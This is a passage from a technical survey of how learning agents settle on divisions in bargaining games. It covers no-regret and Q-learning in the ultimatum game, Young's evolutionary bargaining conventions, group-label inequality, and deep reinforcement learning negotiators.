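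$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x}\;\; \eta\,\langle U^{t}, x\rangle \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - c\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the list of probabilities the agent gives its actions, $U^t$ is the list of totals after $t$ rounds, and $\langle U^t, x\rangle$ is what the agent would have earned on average with those probabilities. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much the totals count. The penalty grows with the distance between $x$ and a *reference point* $c$, which could be a particular offer or threshold. If $c$ is zero, the penalty is smallest when every action has the same probability.

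When $c$ is zero, the probabilities of any two actions still in use differ by $\eta$ times the difference between their totals. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and A is using only two offers. If one offer's total is 1 higher than the other's, A makes that offer with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Once the difference reaches 2, A makes only the offer with the higher total.

With a suitable learning rate, this algorithm is *no-regret*, meaning that over a long run it earns, on average, almost as much as the best single action would have earned, whatever the opponent does. In general, this guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which two agents can satisfy while their strategies keep changing. Kamp and colleagues prove a stronger result for the ultimatum game when the reference point is zero and the menu has more than two steps. For any positive learning rate and any starting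 strategies, the two agents eventually get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium and stay there. Nearly every division on the menu can occur in a Nash equilibrium, though, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they reach the subgame-perfect split.

### How the proof works

The proof tracks the highest threshold that B still uses with positive probability. This threshold can never rise, because a lower threshold accepts every offer that a higher one accepts, and possibly more. But if A stops making offers below B's highest threshold, B accepts every offer it gets. All the thresholds B uses then earn the same, so their probabilities stop changing and B remains willing to refuse lower offers.

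For a menu of tenths, suppose that B's highest threshold is 0.4, and that B uses it with probability $p$. Offering 0.4 gives A 0.6 for certain. Offering 0.3 gives A 0.7, but only when B is using one of its lower thresholds. A prefers to offer 0.4 if

$$0.6 > 0.7\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

So B needs to refuse 0.3 only a little more than 14% of the time to make 0.4 the better offer. B uses its lower thresholds at least as often as its highest one, so if 0.3 does no better than 0.4, no lower offer does either, as Kamp and colleagues show. If the menu has $D$ steps and B's highest threshold is $k/D$, the critical probability of refusal is $1/(D-k+1)$. With steps of a tenth, this is only 1/10 for A to prefer offering 0.1 to offering nothing, but 1/2 for A to prefer offering 0.9 to offering 0.8.

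While A still sometimes offers 0.3, $p$ falls. But while $p$ is above 1/7, A offers 0.3 less and less often. The final split depends on whether A stops offering 0.3 before $p$ falls below 1/7. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and A has already ruled out every offer except 0.3 and 0.4. By Kamp and colleagues' formulas, each step then raises A's probability of offering 0.4 by $0.175\,(p - 1/7)$ and lowers $p$ by 0.12 times A's probability of offering 0.3.

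Let $p$ start at 0.19. If A initially offers 0.4 with probability 0.98, then after three steps it offers only 0.4, $p$ is still 0.186, and the agents keep the 0.6–0.4 split permanently. If that probability instead starts at 0.90, $p$ drops below 1/7 after five steps. A then shifts to lower offers, B abandons the 0.4 threshold, and the same process repeats at lower offers. The two cases have the same rewards and algorithm and differ only in A's starting probability.

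B's highest threshold can fall only a limited number of times, so the process must end. The worst final outcome for B is that A offers 0.1. B gains nothing by accepting an offer of 0, so it is indifferent between thresholds of 0 and 0.1 and uses each half the time, which is enough to make A offer 0.1. When the resource can be split only into tenths, this outcome is subgame-perfect. If learning stops at a higher offer, B is still refusing some positive offers, which it would not do in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

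Kamp and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on how long convergence can take when the learning rate is at most 1. The limit is a tower of exponents with about three times as many levels as the menu has steps, or around thirty levels for a menu in tenths. They don't believe convergence takes anywhere near this long, and in their simulations 8,000 rounds were always enough.

### Where the simulations settled

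The simulations used menus of 10 to 50 steps, learning rates between 0 and 1, and several reference points, including ones the theorem doesn't cover. For each setting, Kamp and colleagues tried every pair of starting strategies in which A makes one definite offer and B has one definite threshold. All runs ended extremely close to a Nash equilibrium. Across the settings, B's final share ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. These results come from menus of 20 steps:

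| Learning rate | A's reference offer | B's reference threshold | B's lowest final share | B's highest final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | none | none | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

When the learning rate was low and both agents had a definite reference point, the starting strategies made no difference, and B ended up with the lower of the two reference points. The starting strategies mattered much more when the learning rate was high. In the last row, they alone determined whether B got a twentieth or four fifths of the surplus.

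Starting with a high threshold didn't reliably help B. On a menu of 30 steps, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no reference point, B ended with at least its starting threshold in only 23% of runs. B usually got less than half. It got more than half in most runs only in settings where A's reference point pulled A toward offering more than half.

If starting strategies matter this much, an agent might choose its own strategically. Kamp and colleagues treat this choice as a game in which each agent tries to guarantee itself the largest final share it can. B can guarantee itself 0.2 in two of the three settings they highlight and 1/6 in the other. They suggest that this could explain offers above the minimum without fairness norms, and 0.2 is at the low end of what people offer. But an agent could only choose this way if it knew where every pair of starting strategies would lead, which is a lot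 to assume of a person in an experiment.

A larger limitation is that the algorithm needs full feedback. After each round, A learns what every possible offer would have earned against B's current probabilities, so it effectively sees how often B would refuse each one. In most real negotiations, a proposer learns only whether the offer it made succeeded.

### Threats in a two-round game

Kamp and colleagues then let B make a counteroffer after refusing. If A refuses that too, both get nothing. Shares are multiples of one fifth, and second-round payoffs are multiplied by a discount factor of 0.1, 0.55 or 0.9. No theorem covers this game, but the runs again ended very close to Nash equilibria. B's highest share was smaller when the discount factor was lower, because a lower factor makes a counteroffer worth less to B.

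Two runs with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5 had very different outcomes. In one, both agents started with offers and thresholds of zero, and they settled on A offering 0.8 and B accepting. If A had offered 0.6, B would have refused and made a counteroffer of 0.2, which A would have accepted. B would then have kept 0.8, worth 0.72 after discounting, so its threat to refuse 0.6 was credible. A's 0.2 would have been worth only 0.18 after discounting, slightly less than the 0.2 it kept by offering 0.8.

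In the other run, A started by offering 0.6 and would have accepted any counteroffer. B started with a threshold of 0.6 and a counteroffer of 0.2. A ended up offering 0.6, and B accepted. A had learned to refuse any counteroffer half the time after offering 0.6, even a counteroffer of 0.2. That threat isn't credible, since refusing 0.2 in the last round gets A nothing. It still worked, because B responded to A's actual probabilities. The most B could expect from refusing the offer was 0.45, by demanding everything and getting it half the time.

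A's bad habit of rejecting counteroffers persisted for the same reason as the responder's bad habit in the one-round game. A learns to accept a counteroffer only from the times B makes it. In the second run, B stopped making counteroffers before A had learned to accept them, so A kept a threat to reject them that it had no reason to carry out, and it gained an extra fifth of the surplus.

Unequal results can also arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that an agent wouldn't carry out. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) models a hiring market in which firms and candidates bargain over wages. Every match produces the same surplus, either side is equally likely to make the first offer, and after a refusal either can pay a cost and return to the market. Candidates differ only in how they bargain and how firms bargain with them. The paper proves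 that two groups of candidates can still get different wages in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, equally large groups and a cost parameter of 0.1, its conditions allow one group to get 0.8 of the surplus and the other 0.2.

Those wages persist because the agents' shared expectations about what each could get elsewhere make the threats credible. A firm that can expect 0.8 from one kind of candidate has a better alternative when it bargains with the other kind, but not one good enough to force an equal split. Kamp and Fish also show that a version of Follow-the-Regularized-Leader with a different penalty can reach unequal Nash equilibria in a simpler game with two players. The starting strategies and the rule for breaking ties determine which equilibrium it reaches. Kamp and colleagues later noted that this version isn't no-regret, which partly motivated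 their own theorem.

### Refusing now for a better offer later

A Q-learner can learn without information about what its other actions would have earned. Zheng and colleagues gave two Q-learners three shares, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, to use as offers and as thresholds. The agents swapped roles after each round and kept a separate table of estimates for each role. Both observed the offer and the threshold from the previous round, and they explored 1% of the time. Each pair played 100 million rounds before the researchers measured its behaviour.

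When the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high, the agents mostly chose the fair value of 0.5 for both their offers and their thresholds. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, about 85% of choices were 0.5 and nearly all the rest were 0.3. Each agent's only reward was its own share.

Whether B should refuse a low offer depends on how much it values future rounds. Suppose B always responds and refusing 0.3 once would make A offer 0.5 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting 0.3 in every round is worth $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$ to B, while refusing once and then getting 0.5 in every later round is worth $0.9 \times 0.5/(1-0.9) = 4.5$. With a discount factor of 0.1, the two values are 0.33 and 0.06, so B should take the low offer.

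By the same calculation, when the discount factor is 0.9, holding out for 0.5 stops being worthwhile once the low offer reaches 0.45. The simulations fit this prediction well. Fair choices dominated when the low offer was 0.1, made up about 80% when it was 0.25, and were roughly as common as low ones when it was 0.45. Changing the generous option of 0.8 made little difference, because the agents abandoned it early.

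At a learning rate of 0.9, each new payoff almost replaces the previous estimate. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, agents that learned this fast moved erratically between fair splits, low splits, and fair offers to responders that would have accepted less. With a discount factor of 0.1, they were even worse at settling on a pattern, with responders accepting any offer and proposers choosing offers almost at random.

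Zheng and colleagues report that, over roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the slow, patient learners dropped offers of 0.8 and combinations that led to refusals. In the combinations that remained, the offer and threshold were both 0.3 or both 0.5, or A offered 0.5 while B's threshold was 0.3. In that last combination, A eventually learned that it could offer less. B then sometimes tried a threshold of 0.5. The fair split became stable if A raised its offer in response; otherwise, B went back to accepting 0.3. Once the agents had formed strong preferences, exploration rarely changed them.

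A responder's indifference can also undo a fair split. While A offers 0.5, B earns the same with a threshold of 0.3 as with one of 0.5, so it has no incentive to keep the higher one. If B happens to lower its threshold and A learns this, A can start offering 0.3.

The pattern was similar whether agents took turns in each role, were assigned roles at random, or kept the same role for the whole run. In a ring of 50 agents that each played with two neighbours, more than 80% of choices were fair in the long run.

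Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of reward is enough to explain fairness. This seems too strong, partly because 0.5 was the only option between a low share and a very generous one. A responder holding out for more than 0.3 had to hold out for an equal split, so we can't tell from these runs whether the agents tended toward equality or toward the next offer up. With a finer menu, they might have settled on 0.4.

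The agents also met the same partner repeatedly and could see what it had just done, unlike players in the one-shot game where subgame perfection gives the responder next to nothing. Refusing 0.3 can be rational for them because it can raise the next offer. A person who refuses a stranger's low offer in a single encounter can't gain in this way, although a habit formed in repeated dealings could carry over. The agents also had tens of thousands of rounds to practise, which people in experiments don't get.

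### Rewarding equal splits directly

A designer can also add fairness to an agent's learning goals. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, each Q-learner keeps one table of estimates for its own payoff and another for fairness. The learner earns a fairness reward whenever both sides receive the same amount, and it chooses actions using a weighted average of the two tables. Roles are fixed, and the menu is again 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.

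Putting more weight on fairness raised the proportion of equal offers from about 85% to nearly 100%. With a fairness reward of 0.2 and little weight on fairness, the responder, B, mostly used a threshold of 0.5. At equal weights, B used 0.3 more often than 0.5, even though A was offering 0.5 almost every time. With a weight of 0.8 on fairness, B mostly used 0.5 again.

When payoff and fairness have equal weight, A has its own reason to offer half, so B no longer needs to threaten it with rejection. With a low acceptance threshold, B still gets something when A explores and offers 0.3. The researchers call this behaviour "forgiving". When fairness has more weight, that small payoff no longer makes up for accepting an unequal split.

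An impasse scores as well on fairness as an even split, because both sides get zero. As the weight on payoff approaches zero, A still offers 0.5, but B becomes indifferent between accepting and refusing. B then uses all three thresholds about equally often and refuses the offer when it uses 0.8, so roughly a third of encounters should end in an impasse. Giving the fairness reward only when the agents reach a deal would remove this problem.

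The same study also tested a version in which A cared only about its payoff and remembered its own last offer but not B's last threshold. When B also gave fairness little or no weight, both agents settled on 0.3, whereas payoff alone had produced about 85% fair choices when A could see the threshold too. By refusing an offer, B gives up payoff now and gains later only if A responds by offering more, and A had lost part of the information it could use to respond. Giving B a strong enough fairness objective restored the equal split, even though A was still learning only to maximize its own share.

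## Learning to make simultaneous demands

Every efficient division is an equilibrium of the Nash demand game, and Nash smoothed the game to single out one of them. The economist Peyton Young used a different method in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). His agents base their expectations on earlier bargainers' demands, and their occasional mistakes determine which division lasts.

In the long run, these agents spend most of their time near a Nash bargaining solution, without needing to know how the other side values its share. According to Dawid and Dermietzel's *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (2004), Young thought the usual common-knowledge assumptions were often unrealistically strong.

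### How precedent becomes a convention

Young's model has two large populations, A and B. In each period, one A-agent meets one B-agent, and both name a demand from a finite menu. Each agent looks at a random sample from a record of the most recent encounters and picks the demand that would have earned it the most against that sample. The new pair of demands then replaces the oldest pair in the record.

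Suppose an A-agent samples 30 encounters, and B-agents demanded 4 units in 21 of them and 6 units in the other 9. Asking for 4 would have earned the A-agent 4 every time. Asking for 6 would have worked 70% of the time and earned an average of 4.2, so the agent asks for 6.

If every encounter in the record is 7–3, every possible sample leads A to ask for 7 and B to ask for 3, and the pattern continues. Young called this a convention, and any efficient division on the menu can become one. Agastya (1994) extended Young's model in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* and concluded that the agents are certain to reach some convention if each side samples less than half of the record.

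If agents occasionally name an arbitrary demand by mistake, every convention eventually breaks down, and the populations keep moving from one to another. Over a long run, the populations spend a definite fraction of their time at each convention. A convention is *stochastically stable* if this fraction doesn't shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer.

### Why the middle is hardest to dislodge

Suppose both sides sample 30 encounters, and by convention A-agents ask for 7 and B-agents for 3. Several B-agents mistakenly ask for 4. If an A-agent finds five such demands in its sample, asking for 7 would have earned it an average of 5.8, so it asks for 6 instead. Later A-agents may sample the same mistakes and also ask for 6. Once enough demands for 6 are in the record, B-agents start asking for 4 deliberately, and the convention becomes 6–4.

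The opposite change takes more mistakes. For a B-agent to give up one of its 3 units, ten of the A-agents in its sample must have asked for 8. Here are the numbers for several conventions:

| Convention (A–B) | B's mistakes needed before A asks for less | A's mistakes needed before B asks for less |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6–4 | 5 | 8 |
| 7–3 | 5 | 10 |
| 8–2 | 4 | 15 |

An equal split takes six mistakes to dislodge, while the other splits in the table take at most five. If agents err once in a thousand encounters, six mistakes close together are very roughly a thousand times rarer than five. As the error rate falls, the populations therefore spend almost all their time at 5–5. The full proof adds up the fewest mistakes needed to reach each convention from all the others, and the convention with the smallest total is the stable one.

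With other utilities, A concedes a step of size $h$ when the proportion of its sample containing the higher demand reaches

$$\frac{u_A(x)-u_A(x-h)}{u_A(x)},$$

which is the fraction of its utility that the concession would cost. Multiplying this by the sample size gives the number of mistakes required. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two sample sizes. When $h$ is small, the convention that is hardest to dislodge is the one where both sides would give way after the same number of mistakes:

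$$s_A\,\frac{u_A'(x)}{u_A(x)} = s_B\,\frac{u_B'(1-x)}{u_B(1-x)}.$$

This is also the condition for maximizing $u_A(x)^{s_A}\,u_B(1-x)^{s_B}$. If the samples are equally large, the resulting split maximizes Nash's product. For example, if B's utility is the square root of its share, giving up 1% of the share lowers that utility by only about 0.5%. B therefore concedes after about half as many mistakes as it would if its utility equaled its share, and A ends up with two thirds, as in Nash's formula.

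### The value of a larger sample

If the samples differ in size, the side with the larger sample gets the larger share. Suppose A samples 40 encounters and B samples 20, and both value their shares at face value. The formula gives A two thirds, or 7 units if demands must be whole numbers. A few unusual demands make up a smaller part of A's sample than of B's, so A is slower to react to them.

Gallo (2011) extends this to social networks. Groups with many connections, spread evenly among their members, get a better deal. Gallo finds that this prediction is consistent with the different prices that Asian and white buyers paid at New York's wholesale fish market.

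In Agastya's version of the game, when the two demands are compatible, each side gets its demand plus a fixed fraction of any surplus left unclaimed. The side with the larger fraction ends up with less in the long run. Suppose A gets all of the unclaimed surplus and the convention is a 7–3 split. An A-agent that asks for 6 still gets 7 when B asks for 3, and it avoids an impasse if B asks for 4. A single mistaken demand for 4 by B in the A-agent's sample is therefore enough to make it ask for less.

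### The conditions for Nash's solution

For the division to come close to the Nash solution, with each side weighted by its sample size, Young's model needs several conditions:

- Every encounter pairs one member of each population. Within a population, all agents have the same utility function and sample size, and no agent prefers a gamble to its average payoff for certain.
- The steps on the menu are small.
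- Each side samples less than half of the record and chooses the best reply to its sample without considering later encounters.
- Mistakes can produce any demand, and their probability doesn't depend on what they cost. (Agastya's proof allows only mistakes one step away from a best reply.)
- Mistakes are very rare, and the process runs long enough for the starting point not to matter.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull relaxed the condition on best replies in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (1999). Their clever agents work out how the other side would reply to the record of past play, then reply to that. This sometimes gives them an advantage, but if everyone has equally good information about past play, the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome.

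The result depends more on the kind of mistakes agents make. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) uses the logit rule, under which agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff, and derives new solutions for the demand game. For a related game, *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* reports experiments in which people's departures from best replies depended on payoffs and favored some directions over others. The researchers think this makes the egalitarian solution, in which both sides gain equally, the most likely long-run norm.

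Bargaining outcomes also depend on the payoffs for incompatible or wasteful demands. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) studied a game in which both sides get nothing unless they name the same arrangement. In one example, three arrangements give the two sides payoffs of 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5. A side getting 1 will try for 3–3 once it expects a quarter of its partners to do the same, but a side getting 3 will try for 5 only once it expects three eighths to agree. The 3–3 arrangement therefore lasts longest.

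In general, this game selects an arrangement that comes close to maximizing the worse-off side's payoff, after rescaling each side's utilities so that its best possible result is 1. When there are many arrangements to choose from, the selected arrangement is close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the square-root case, A would therefore get about 0.618 instead of two thirds. So agents that learn in much the same way can reach different theoretical solutions, depending on whether they name shares or whole agreements.

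### Populations that keep clashing

A 7–3 convention is impossible when all the agents belong to one population and can't tell each other apart, because an agent doesn't know whether it should be the one to ask for 7. The population can instead settle into a wasteful mixture of demands.

Suppose half the agents demand 1/3 of the surplus and half demand 2/3. The modest agents always get 1/3. The greedy ones get 2/3 when they meet a modest partner and nothing otherwise, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer that demands 1/2 gets it from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, so it averages 1/4. It does worse than both existing types, so it can't spread, even though the population is wasting a third of the surplus.

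If strategies spread when they earn more than average, most starting mixtures of strategies still lead to equal division. Freeborn (2022), in *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games*, credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with showing that equal division has the largest *basin of attraction*, the set of starting mixtures that lead to a given outcome. When the possible demands are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, a numerical calculation shows that a little over 70% of starting mixtures lead to equal division and the rest lead to the wasteful outcome.

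*Correlated matching*, in which agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, makes the wasteful mixture easier to invade. Suppose an agent meets its own kind with probability $r$ and otherwise meets a partner at random. The greedy agents clash more often, so their share of the population falls until they again average 1/3. A newcomer that demands 1/2 averages $1/4 + r/2$. This is more than 1/3 when $r$ is above 1/6, so equal division can then invade the mixture.

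Agents that learn from their own experience instead of copying successful strategies can also get stuck with poor outcomes. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents that could demand 30%, 50% or 70% of the surplus. Each agent remembered its last few partners' demands and usually chose the best reply to them, but occasionally chose at random. One population of 100 agents was close to an equal split after 80 periods. Another, which started differently, had divided into aggressive and passive agents by period 150. Its members each got about a quarter of the surplus on average, half of what an equal split would give them.

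The split persisted for more than a billion periods. An agent that has faced only demands for 30 and 70 has no reason to demand 50, because demanding 70 earns more against 30, and demands for 50 and 70 both fail against 70. So demands for 50 come only from random choices and from the few agents that have faced such demands.

In theory, the equal split still prevails in the very long run when memories are long, the population is large relative to memory length, and random choices are rare. But Axtell and colleagues found that the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with memory length and population size. With only 10 agents and a 10% chance of choosing at random, it took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 encounters, and about a million when they remembered 18. Axtell and colleagues point out that people can't have a million such encounters each. Software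 agents can in simulation, but with larger populations the wait would soon be too long for them too. It could be much shorter if agents mostly met their neighbours, because a small group can switch to equal division more easily than a whole society.

### Labels and unequal conventions

Axtell and colleagues then divided 100 agents into two visibly labeled groups of 50. The labels had no effect on payoffs or abilities, but agents kept separate memories of how each group had treated them. In one run, after 225 periods, agents split equally within their own group, but one group demanded 70 from the other and got it. Each group's expectations were now correct, so neither had a reason to change its demands.

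Unequal divisions are wasteful in a single population because nothing determines which agent asks for more, and labels solve that problem. In some runs of the same model, all agents split equally. In others, the two groups split equally with each other, but agents inside one group kept making incompatible demands. In another run, members of the dominant group split equally among themselves, while members of the weaker group made incompatible demands on each other.

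Equality both between and within groups is the only stochastically stable outcome here when memories are long and populations are large. But unequal conventions lasted too long for Axtell and colleagues to measure, even with 10 agents in each group and memories of 10 encounters. Under comparable settings, a population without labels left the clashing state in roughly a thousand periods. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) reports that later simulations produced similar results when agents met only through a grid network. The labels don't need to mean anything, so any visible difference between software agents, such as their developer's name, could have the same effect.

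### The advantage of adapting slowly

In Young's model, the side with the larger sample benefits from reacting slowly. The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found a related effect between labelled groups, in which the group that adapts more slowly can gain the larger share.

For example, suppose two groups bargain over 10 units, and half the agents in each group start by asking for 4 and half by asking for 6. Asking for 4 earns 4, while asking for 6 earns an average of only 3. Both groups therefore start to shift toward 4, and the group that learns faster shifts more quickly. Once more than two thirds of its members ask for 4, agents in the slower group do better by asking for 6. The faster group then has even more reason to ask for 4, and the slower group ends up with 60% of the units.

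Adapting quickly helps in other cases. If the two demands are 3 and 7 and the groups again start half and half, asking for 7 earns 3.5 on average and asking for 3 earns 3. Both groups therefore shift toward asking for 7, and the faster one first reaches the point where the other group does better by asking for 3. The faster group ends up with 70%. Adapting slowly therefore helps when both groups start out asking for too much, but hurts when both start out asking for too little.

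Group size alone can make one group learn faster than the other. If 10 agents of one kind and 90 of another meet at random, about 91% of a small-group agent's encounters are with the large group, while only about 10% of a large-group agent's encounters are with the small group. Each member of the small group gets nine times as much experience with the other side, so the small group tends to adapt faster, which can help or hurt its members.

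### When some agents can adjust to their partner

The agents described so far choose a demand without knowing exactly whom they face. The economist Tore Ellingsen studied a population that mixes *obstinate* agents, which stick to a fixed demand, with *responsive* agents, which recognize their partner's strategy and adapt to it. Two responsive agents split equally, and a responsive agent facing an obstinate one takes whatever is left. In Ellingsen's analysis, the only stable populations consist of a majority of obstinate agents that demand half and a minority of responsive agents, so every encounter ends in an equal split.

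Dawid and Dermietzel tested this with an evolutionary algorithm in which 100 agents bargained over shares in tenths for 50,000 periods. From time to time, agents copied the strategy of a more successful agent, with a 1% chance of picking a random strategy instead. When all the strategies were obstinate, almost everyone quickly came to demand half. After the researchers added the responsive strategy, the agents went through repeated periods of disagreement and large departures from the equal split.

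Responsive agents and obstinate agents that demand half earn the same when no other types are present, so chance can change their proportions. An obstinate newcomer that demands 0.9 gets it from responsive partners but gets nothing from those that demand half. If more than 5/9 of the population is responsive, the newcomer earns more than 0.5 on average and its strategy spreads. Agents that demand 0.9 then start meeting each other and getting nothing.

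How far agents strayed from the equal split also depended on how often they updated their strategies, whether they all updated at once, and how many others they could observe. Dawid and Dermietzel conclude that proofs of local stability can be misleading about populations with persistent noise. They also mention that earlier simulations with 1,000 agents and no random changes stayed close to the theory in most cases.

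### Two learners without a population

Freeborn simulated two agents that learned using Roth and Erev's reinforcement learning model and had to invent their own demands. At first, each could ask for everything, ask for nothing, or try a new demand chosen at random. Over 10,000 runs of 100,000 rounds, the average demand was 0.46 and the average reward 0.42, so the agents wasted about 15% of the resource.

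Both agents earned the same reward on average, but individual runs were often unequal. The difference between the two agents' rewards was typically 0.20, and an agent's average reward fell between 0.4 and 0.6 only 46% of the time. These figures include the early rounds, when the agents were still learning, so they overstate how much practised agents would waste. One method of letting the agents forget old strategies made outcomes fairer and more efficient, while another made them fairer but more wasteful.

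Much simpler agents can reach fairer splits. In *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange* (Nax, 2015), each agent knows only its own demand and payoff. It sometimes raises its demand by one step after a success, and after a failure it lowers its demand by one step with a probability proportional to that demand. If the agents are at 7–3 and one asks for too much, the agent with the larger demand is more likely to lower it. Nax proves that agents following this rule split almost equally most of the time, whatever their starting demands.

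The equal split depends on both agents being equally likely to back down from the same demand. If A were half as likely as B to back down, they would balance only when A's demand was twice B's, so A would get about two thirds. The rule also keeps producing small impasses because agents never stop testing whether they can get more. When two agents make demands in twentieths of the resource, Nax's limit on how often they experiment keeps impasses below about 9% of rounds.

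An agent can instead try to predict its partner. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, built one that counts how its opponent has responded to each of its demands. It turns these counts into probabilities and calculates the policy with the highest expected reward over the remaining rounds. The researchers report that this led to coordinated demands, more frequent agreement and higher profits. But the agent's reward included both its own profit and a term for how fully the two sides used the available money, so the designers had given it a reason to coordinate.

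## Neural networks trained together in longer negotiations

In longer negotiations, a Q-learner's table of estimates becomes too large to use. In *Deal or No Deal*, two players take up to ten turns proposing how to divide a few books, hats and basketballs. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the first player alone can face about 13 trillion situations. A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network, which lets the agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Other agents use *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, making those that earned high rewards more likely.

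Most experiments give both networks the same kind of reward, the same patience and, on average, equally valuable resources, so an equal split does little to distinguish between the theories. Other experiments make the networks unequal, for example in their attitude to risk.

### Risk aversion

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two deep Q-network agents move across a grid and claim the cells they step on. Each agent's share is the fraction of cells it has claimed by the end. If either steps on a cell the other has already claimed, the game stops and both get −1. This is much like a Nash demand game in which the agents make their demands one cell at a time.

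To make agents risk-averse, the researchers used a network that estimates the probability of each possible return from an action, whereas an ordinary deep Q-network estimates only the average return. A risk-averse agent then values each action by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. Suppose a bold move yields a share of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and a clash, worth −1, with probability 0.1, while a cautious move always yields 0.3. The bold move averages 0.35, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. An agent that considers only the worst fifth of outcomes values the bold move at −0.25 and takes the cautious one.

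After 120,000 games, an agent tended to get a smaller share the more risk-averse it was, and a larger share the more risk-averse its partner was. Schmid and colleagues plotted the shares as a heat map and reported only this trend in the text, without figures for the splits.

The direction of the result agrees with Nash's formula, but the experiment doesn't test the exact split. In the square-root case, B is risk-averse because it values each additional unit less, even when nothing is uncertain. The agents on the grid value a certain share at face value and become cautious only when they might clash. Averaging a utility function over possible outcomes can't reproduce their judgments, so Nash's formula, as it stands, gives no number to compare with the heat map. A simpler explanation for the result is that a cautious agent avoids cells its partner might take, so it claims fewer.

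Schmid and colleagues also trained a buyer and a seller in a setting where only the seller knew the product's quality. The pair was least likely to agree when high and low quality were about equally common.

### Turn order and patience

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained policy-gradient agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items, which changed from game to game. The agents took turns making proposals until one accepted, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns.

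When every game had a limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until turn nine and then make a lopsided offer. The second agent could use the last turn only to accept, because the first agent would have no turn left to answer a new proposal. Delay carried no penalty, so backward induction also gives the advantage to whoever makes the last offer that can still be accepted. Self-interested agents that exchanged only proposals took 9.99 turns on average.

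Cao and colleagues removed this advantage by varying the limit at random between four and ten turns. When agents could exchange both proposals and free-form messages, the average negotiation shortened from 10 turns to 3.4, and the agents' combined reward rose from 76% to 87% of the maximum. A random end gives both sides a reason to settle early, as the risk of breakdown does in the model of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky. Cao and colleagues reported combined rewards for the fixed limit, so their results don't show how lopsided the final offers were.

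Small details of the rules can therefore reverse the prediction. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains deep Q-networks in an alternating-offers game with ten turns and a discount factor of 0.99. If the two sides were dividing one resource and knew each other's values, the first proposer should get about 5% of it when the tenth offer can be accepted, and about 96% when only the first nine can. The actual game has several items with private values, so neither figure applies directly.

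That study evaluates its agents by *regret*, the amount an agent could gain by switching to a better strategy. Other recent work also looks for strong replies or equilibria. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) uses deep Q-networks to find best replies in a game where players have private values and outside offers. In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most of the training methods reliably reached approximate equilibria in Deal or No Deal. But a bargaining game can have many equilibria, so the split is hard to predict from low regret alone. A direct way to test the effect of patience would be to train pairs of networks with discount factors of, say, 0.95 and 0.9 to divide a single resource, and check whether the more patient one gets 0.69 of it when it goes first.

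Learning can match a precise theoretical prediction in a small enough game. Rawat applied a regret-minimizing method to a two-period sale in which the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the product. In cases where theory predicts that the seller never opens with the higher price, the learned strategy did so with probability at most 0.001. The method was given a complete description of the game tree, which was tiny.

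*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) gives indirect evidence on patience, because the opponents were programs that did not learn and whose demands fell as time passed. If such an opponent concedes at a steady rate over 20 rounds, a learner gets $(t/20)\,\delta^t$ of its maximum by settling in round $t$. The best time to settle is $-1/\ln\delta$, which is about round 9.5 when the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9 and round 19.5 when it is 0.95. On average, Chang's agents made offers that led to agreement within about 8% of the best time. More patient agents therefore waited longer and got more, as one would expect.

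### Results near the Nash point

According to Cao and colleagues, self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly when they exchanged proposals. Each agent earned roughly the same fraction of the value it placed on the whole pool of items. Both earned more than half, which was possible because they wanted different items. The agents also compromised, with final rewards 0.24 lower for the first agent and 0.18 lower for the second than their opening proposals would have given them.

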